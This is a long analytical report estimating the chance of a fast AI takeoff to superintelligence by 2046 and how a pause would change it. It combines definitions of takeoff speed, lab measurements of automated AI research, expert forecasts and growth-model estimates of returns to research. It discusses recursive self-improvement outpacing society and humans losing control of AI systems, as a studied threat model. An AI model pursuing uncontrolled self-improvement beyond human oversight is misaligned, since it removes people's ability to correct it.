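# How likely is a fast takeoff to superintelligence by 2046, and would a pause make it more or less likely?

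## What counts as a fast takeoff to superintelligence by 2046

A takeoff is the period between artificial intelligence (AI) that matches human experts at AI research and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers expect this period to last decades, and others expect months. The short estimates rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that are good at AI research help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but also that it could move too fast for society to respond to dangers and that humans could lose control of the systems.

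We need an exact definition of a fast takeoff to estimate the probability of one before the end of 2046, and to judge whether a pause in work on today's kind of AI would raise or lower that probability. Writers on the subject have used "fast" and "takeoff" in several incompatible ways.

### How developers train today's models

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. Each consists of a huge number of adjustable numerical values and a fixed scheme for combining them, called the transformer. The values start out random. The developer's computers give the model a piece of text, compare its guess at the next word or word-fragment with the real one, and shift the values slightly to improve the guess. They repeat this over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train the model further on demonstrations by experts. In mathematics and programming,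 where a computer can check an answer, the model also learns from whether its own attempts succeed. A training run can take three months or more. An agent is a trained model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to work through a task step by step.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). More training compute generally yields a more capable model, but the training method matters too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. The paper gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, the training time needed to match it at predicting text had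 fallen by a factor of 700, which works out to an average of about 2.5-fold a year over seven years.

Estimates of how quickly AI models in general become more efficient to train vary a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3-fold a year for the initial training on text, and two for the whole training process, of 3.5-fold and 10-fold. Another estimate for initial training is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. These rates imply that efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months at 3-fold a year and about every three and a half months at 10-fold, a difference that matters for any forecast of a takeoff in months.

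Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For illustration, if a developer uses four times as much training compute as last year and efficiency has tripled, effective compute has grown twelvefold. Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a developer can put a better AI system to work on the next one almost immediately. A takeoff of less than a year would therefore have to come mostly from better software running on existing chips.

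### The argument from Good to Chalmers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

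Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument as premises, so that a doubter has to say which one is false:

- **Equivalence:** before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **Extension:** if there is such AI, there will soon after be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers calls this AI+.
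- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will soon after be AI++, or superintelligence. His suggested bar is an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A pause on AI development is clearly active prevention, so someone can accept the argument and still think a pause would work.

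The argument depends mostly on amplification. Chalmers defends it by imagining a chain of AIs, each of which builds a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed step. The chain continues only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence produces only a 5% gain in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Compounding those gains gives a limit of about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. Whether AI research behaves like that is an empirical question, and the measurements come from work on the mathematics of acceleration.

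A different objection is that "intelligence" may not be one thing. Chalmers replies that the argument requires only a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises along with the first. This makes the argument narrower than Good's, because programming ability could explode while an ability that depends on different things barely improves.

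The argument also leaves the speed open. Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, since AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain, but his premises don't require that speed. A person could accept all three premises and expect superintelligence forty years after human-level AI.

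### Competing definitions of speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI, according to the forum post *Redefining Fast Takeoff*. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a note for the research group AI Impacts, writes that Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On that scale, a one-year takeoff is moderate. Much of the later discussion of "fast" takeoff concerns events that Bostrom would have called moderate.

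In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano used world economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years works out to growth of about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring upheaval. Kokotajlo checked the historical record for anything faster than slow by this test and found two apparent cases. In one, between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled within 4,000. The other, based on much thinner records, coincides with the beginnings of agriculture.

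"Slow" here means smooth. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word is misleading because a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, objected to using economic growth to measure takeoff speed. He mainly expected world growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended human life. He argued that regulation and habit delay the use of new technology. For example, he said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the wait. Even if his forecast is wrong, world output depends on how quickly firms and governments adopt AI, and AI can improve for some time before they do.

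Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from economics. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and show that the self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind. AI research could therefore accelerate even if the wider economy does not.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. At ten times the earlier pace, a year's worth of advances would take about five weeks. This definition is closer to what worries people than one based on world output. But it sets no endpoint, so an explosion in this sense could start and then fade well short of superintelligence, and they concede that a precise test for one still has to be developed.

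Cunningham and colleagues define the stages more strictly. They call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not companies replace the humans. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to make progress speed up even if the supply of human labour and training compute stays fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Automation does not guarantee acceleration, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Acceleration can also be modest, with the pace of progress rising by only a few percent a year.

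Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity in the equations will literally happen. He also shows that something can grow faster than any exponential curve without approaching infinity at any particular date. From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues define it.

### One history under four definitions

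The same events can be a fast takeoff under one of these definitions and not under another. Consider a hypothetical history, in which all dates and quantities are assumptions. Between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033, AI systems that are still weaker than human researchers spread through the economy, and world output doubles. In January 2034 an AI system matches human experts at AI research for the same cost, and human-level ability at other work follows within weeks. Its developer adds no chips or staff, but AI progress keeps accelerating, and the next ten months bring as much of it as the previous six years. In November 2034 the developer has a superintelligence. New factories and power stations take time to build, so world output does not double within a single year until 2036.

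| Definition | What it measures | Verdict on this history |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling | Slow |
| Chan and colleagues | Years of AI progress in months or less | Intelligence explosion |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Acceleration with labour and compute fixed; infinite capability in finite time | Self-sustaining acceleration, no explosion |

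The mismatch can also run the other way. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. As an illustration, if the rest of the economy stays at 100 units and the AI part starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold every year, total output at yearly intervals is 100.01, 100.1, 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. Although the AI part grows at a constant rate, growth in the total rises from 9% to 82% to 450% in consecutive years. Output doubles within a year before it has completed any four-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. It would still count as fast if AI took six years to get from expert-level research to superintelligence.

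### The event to forecast

In this forecast, a fast takeoff means that AI goes from matching human experts at AI research to superintelligence within about a year, and gets there by the end of 2046. The one-year limit is arbitrary, so a two-year limit serves as a second test. The imagined history of 2034 counts as fast under both limits.

A takeoff needs a defined starting point because the choice can change its measured length by years. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Counting from that point, in 2026, the imagined takeoff would last eight years. Another possible starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI). A report on takeoff speeds from the funder Open Philanthropy defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. But AI research may well be automated before most other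 work, since it is largely digital and has many clear measures of success, so counting from AGI could miss much of the takeoff. Expert-level AI research is a better starting point because the loop could then run without human researchers.

The endpoint needs a clear definition for a similar reason. An AI that was far ahead of humans in code and mathematics, but still depended on slow laboratory work to learn biology, would not be superintelligent in the sense used here. Lowering the bar to "superhuman at programming" would give a much higher probability for what sounds like the same event. Even the stricter definition is somewhat vague, because there is no agreed test for "far exceeds the best humans", so forecasts based on it are somewhat vague too.

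The forecast needs an end date because a forecast without one can never turn out wrong, and a longer window can only raise the probability. The date matters even more when considering a pause. If a takeoff would have finished in 2045 and a three-year pause delays it to 2048, the pause lowers the probability of a takeoff by 2046 even though it only postpones the event.

The chance of a fast takeoff by 2046 is the product of an arrival probability, *a*, and a speed probability, *f*. The arrival probability is the chance that AI matches human experts at AI research early enough for a takeoff to finish by the end of 2046. For a takeoff that lasts a full year, that means by the end of 2045. The speed probability is the chance that the takeoff is fast if AI reaches that level in time. Cases in which progress stalls before superintelligence lower *f*.

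People often confuse "a takeoff, if it comes, will be fast" with "a fast takeoff is likely". The first claim depends only on *f*, while the second depends on the product of *a* and *f*. For example, if one forecaster puts *a* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.9, and another puts *a* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, both get 18% for a fast takeoff. But evidence that AI research is close to automation would raise the first forecaster's estimate a lot and the second's hardly at all. A fast takeoff is more likely than not only if *a* and *f* are both above 0.5, and even 0.7 for each gives only 49%.

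Chalmers judged the two claims very differently in 2010. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he thought it reasonable to suppose that getting from there to superintelligence would take only years.

The *f* in this multiplication should be the value for arrivals inside the window, and it may differ between an arrival in 2029 and one in 2044, when developers might own far more computing hardware. A pause could therefore lower *a* by delaying arrival and also raise *f*.

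## Estimating when AI research will be automated

The arrival probability, *a*, is the chance that AI matches human experts at AI research by about the end of 2045. Measurements from 2026 show how much of this work AI already does and how quickly its share is growing, but they are limited. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting the automation of AI research. Almost all of this evidence depends on what AI companies choose to release.

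### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. The model's horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude.

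A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works. In a passage that Ftrain reproduces, Anthropic compares METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 5 hours, with ordinary use of its programming agent, where 99.9% of turns end within about 42 minutes. METR's setting is idealized, with no human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

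The tasks also limit how long a horizon METR can measure. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. If a model can finish nearly everything in the test, the test can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. The measure with the longest record is therefore no longer reliable for the strongest models, just as their horizons reach the length of real research tasks.

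### How much of the work AI does inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its own software, up from the low single digits at the start of 2025. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, Google says less precisely that it uses AI, to varying degrees, "in almost all work that involves writing code or configuration, technical design, research ideation".

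The share of code written by AI is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much research is automated. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. The volume of code merged per day at Anthropic had risen eightfold, but Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, similarly points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review is the new constraint at the company.

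Anthropic has since tried to measure the automation of research directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale's levels. At AL0, a person works without AI. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with nobody involved.

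In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The percentage also depends on how one divides the research into units, and a quarter of the units may not account for a quarter of the value.

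Two points from a prototype index can't show what curve the index will follow. If it follows the standard S-shaped curve, as the spread of technologies often does, then 1% in February and 26% in August imply 90% around February 2027. Even at 100% at AL4, people would still choose the problems and supervise the work, so this would fall short of AI that matches experts at the whole job.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model line, fails some of the company's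 research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study with access to interviews and internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, summed up the conclusion by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions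 to model training on its own.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR and Anthropic also disagree about how far automation has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

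### Open-ended research

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run. Research also involves choosing what to try and deciding when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this with "shadow evaluations". An agent gets the central question of a good paper that nobody outside the project has seen, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper, having spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

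They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer matches what a model was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credits for experiments, and open access to the web.

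The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The same group's median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%.

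The agents failed at deciding what to do. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak tests. The agent working on the personas question had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it tried only one and stopped exploring after five hours, once it had some basic positive results. The other agent tested a handful of signals inside the model, found nothing and concluded that no such signal exists, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap". Both runs finished with more than half of the usage budget unused.

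The agents were told to consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agent's own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims but didn't change direction. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal, and its weakness in producing research might not last. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

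Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result isn't peculiar to one model. But stronger models have appeared since, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has others it hasn't released, so public tests lag behind the models companies use internally.

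Kirgis and colleagues also concede that they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. Clark's case for early automation rests on the view that little of that progress does. In his account, researchers mostly scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix the problem and scale up again. Ideas as important as the transformer come along only occasionally. He concedes that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not need to.

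His evidence is strong for tasks with a clear measure of success. On a test of reproducing published results from the original code, the top score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On an Anthropic task that asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model, the average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. AI did less well at further training small models to do well on standard tests. The best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams had made.

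Clark and Kirgis and colleagues therefore agree on most of the facts: AI can do the engineering but has poor research judgment. If progress comes mainly from engineering, AI research could be automated in two or three years. If it depends on judgment, the date depends on how quickly AI's judgment improves, and nobody has a trend line for that.

### The extrapolation to mid-2028

Chan and colleagues report that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolations start from METR's time horizons, which doubled roughly every 7 months at first and about every 3 months since 2024. Anthropic puts the current doubling time at 4 months.

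The calculation starts from 12 hours, the value for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and covers the 28 months to June 2028. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings by June 2028 | Horizon in June 2028 | When the horizon reaches 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.3 | about 7,700 hours | mid-2027 |
| 4 months | 7 | about 1,500 hours | late 2027 |
| 7 months | 4 | about 190 hours | spring 2029 |

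The claim holds comfortably at either of the faster rates. At the old rate, AI in mid-2028 could do tasks that take a person a little over one working month.

The extrapolation assumes that the fast rate lasts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this rate will fall back in 2026 or 2027 because developers can't keep expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses the model's own attempts, as quickly as they have. They could expand it quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep multiplying a share that is already large. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that one jump in early 2026 came from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, asks how much later AI would be able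 to complete month-long tasks if growth in compute slowed around 2028.

Even if the doubling time lengthened from 3 months to 7 months after December 2026, the horizon would still grow from about 120 hours at the end of 2026 to about 720 hours in June 2028, which is more than four months of work.

The success rate is a bigger problem. An AI with a 50% horizon of three months fails at half of its three-month projects, and a failure that nobody notices until the end can waste the full three months. If dependable work needs a 50% horizon ten times as long as the project (an illustrative figure), reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 23 months at the rates in the table.

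The most questionable assumption is that METR's tasks resemble research. The agents' failure in the shadow evaluations doesn't refute it. The human authors had worked on those questions for months, far longer than any time horizon METR had measured, so the trend already implied that agents would fail in 2026. It also implies that they will begin to pass such tests around 2028. If time horizons grow to hundreds of hours and agents still abandon good hypotheses after an afternoon, METR's measure doesn't apply to open-ended research.

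The exact doubling time hardly matters for a forecast that runs to 2046. Suppose expert-level research requires a horizon of 10,000 hours, or about five working years. That is 9.7 doublings from 12 hours, so a doubling every two years from February 2026 would be enough to reach it by the end of 2045. Even the old trend was far faster than that. A low value of *a* therefore needs a justification other than slower growth on the same trend. Progress could stop, the horizon might not capture an ability that research needs, or governments or companies could halt the work.

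### What the forecasters are forecasting

Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. By this he means an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Of the prominent forecasts, this is the closest to the event that *a* describes, though a system could build a successor without matching the best human researchers, or at a much higher cost. Clark works for a company that is trying to automate AI research, so he has better information than most forecasters but also a conflict of interest.

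His employer's official forecast is even earlier. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the US government, in which the company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. METR's findings from October 2026 don't fit well with that date. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, but companies can miss their targets.

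*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This means AI that can do the coding work of a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. It is an earlier milestone than automated research, which also requires choosing what to investigate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of that scenario. He adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

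Forecasters outside the companies mostly answer questions about AGI. In July 2026, the median prediction of about 1,900 forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To count, a system must pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car by following instructions. An AI could run an entire research laboratory without the robotic skill to assemble the car.

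*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without major disruption. Their 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year difference suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The survey is also old by the standards of the field. The 50% date for tasks had moved from 2060 to 2047 in the single year since the previous survey.

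In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The paper's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

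### From a conditional median to a probability

The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives an 80% chance. The forecasts therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. This is an approximation because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

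Converting the estimate for 2050 into one for the end of 2045 requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over the years. If the conditional 50% is spread evenly over the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050, 39.6% falls in the 19 years to the end of 2045, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 32%. If AGI instead has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, the conditional probability is 1 − 2^(−19/24), or 42%, and the result is 34%. The choice makes little difference because 2045 is close to the median.

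The assumed spread of probability over the years matters more when the median is far from 2045. The Metaculus median is 2032, and the same constant yearly chance gives an 89% probability by 2045. But someone who believes that progress will either lead to automation soon or stall for decades could share that median and give a much lower probability. For the AI Impacts survey, a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates is enough to estimate the probability by 2045.

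| Forecast | Milestone | As stated | Chance by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI able to build its own successor | over 60% by the end of 2028 | over 60% |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | median October 2032 | about 89% |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | about 46% |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | about 14% |
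| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI in all mainly non-physical occupations | 80% by 2100, median 2050 if so | 32–34% |

None of the figures in the last column can be used directly as *a*. AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it would include AI that is good at AI research. But AI could match the best AI researchers and still be worse than a good lawyer or film editor. A 33% chance of AGI by 2045 therefore implies at least about a 33% chance of automated AI research by then, and probably more, since AI research may well be automated before most other work. One reason for a lower estimate is that the best AI researchers are well above the 90th percentile of their occupation, so matching them is a higher bar in that field than the definition of AGI sets.

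The dates for early milestones, such as a superhuman coder or an AI research intern, are too early to use for *a*, because these systems can arrive years before AI that chooses good research questions.

### A working value for *a*

We can combine all this by splitting the period in two. Let *p* be the chance that AI reaches expert-level research by the end of 2032, roughly by continuing present trends. Let *q* be the chance that, if it hasn't by then, it does by the end of 2045, whether through slower progress or a new method. Then *a* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*.

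The values of *p* and *q* are judgments. Setting *p* to 0.5 and *q* to 0.6 makes *a* 0.8. A sceptic who thinks research judgment is a separate problem that present methods won't solve might choose 0.3 and 0.4, which gives 0.58. Someone who largely agrees with Clark might choose 0.7 for both, which gives 0.91. All three estimates assume that nobody imposes a long pause.

The middle value is well above the expert panel's figure of about a third, partly because the panel's milestone is broader. The Forecasting Research Institute itself has also concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. New evidence could still lower the estimate. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models. If agents with far longer time horizons keep failing in the same way, the sceptic's 0.58 would be easier to defend than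 0.8.

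## Testing whether automated research would speed itself up

Once AI matches human experts at AI research, the length of the takeoff depends largely on whether progress accelerates. A developer could run far more automated researchers than it could hire human researchers, but the remaining improvements would be harder to find than those people have already made. The speed probability, *f*, depends on which effect is stronger.

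### The growth equation

Most models of this problem use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of an economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, for example its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *E* is the amount of research labour, human or automated.

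The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour speeds up progress at any given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder improvements get as the software gets better. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality.

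Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) × E^λ. While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. After full automation, it depends on the software itself. Suppose a developer's stock of chips stays fixed but models become twice as efficient to run. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* equals *A* times some constant *k*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

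growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research effort. When research is fully automated, the software's percentage growth rate rises as the software improves if *r* is above 1, stays constant if *r* equals 1, and falls if *r* is below 1. Even when *r* is below 1, AI systems keep improving AI systems, but not quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty.

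The substitution is less secure for gains in training efficiency, which produce better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues get the same condition by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they admit is questionable.

### Estimates of *r*

The equation also lets researchers estimate *r* from past data, before AI automates anything. If research effort and software quality both grow at steady percentage rates, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of quality. So *r* is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles every year and quality quadruples, *r* is 2.

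*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compares it with existing estimates of how quickly software improved in each field. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies the chess program Stockfish, whose developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024. It measures gains in the program's efficiency by how much less computing Stockfish needed to play equally well.

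Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these results with a new estimate and with two others. One of the two comes from a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and the other from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
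| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, by domain | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

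The ranges for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals, and those for Erdil and colleagues and for Tadepalli are 95% intervals. Most central values are above 1, but most ranges extend well below it. The estimates aren't fully independent, because they share methods and some data.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* for language models using OpenAI's resources instead of paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, and assumed that software efficiency grew about threefold a year. Those inputs imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold, compared with 1.89 from counting papers.

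### Why the estimates could be wrong

It is hard to measure how much research went into any particular improvement. The transformer uses residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the effort behind it. Counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out the university research that the company drew on. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computing probably grew more slowly at universities than at the companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth rate of research effort and raise *r*.

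Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem for chess. One could count only the people working on the leading chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count starts low and can grow much faster than the broad one, which makes *r* look smaller.

They also report that often none of the available measures of research effort predicts progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). Research obviously does affect progress, but the data are too noisy to show how much, so an estimate of *r* can depend more on its assumptions than on the data.

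The measures of progress have flaws too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the initial training on text, such as better use of tools. Chan and colleagues note that including them could raise *r*.

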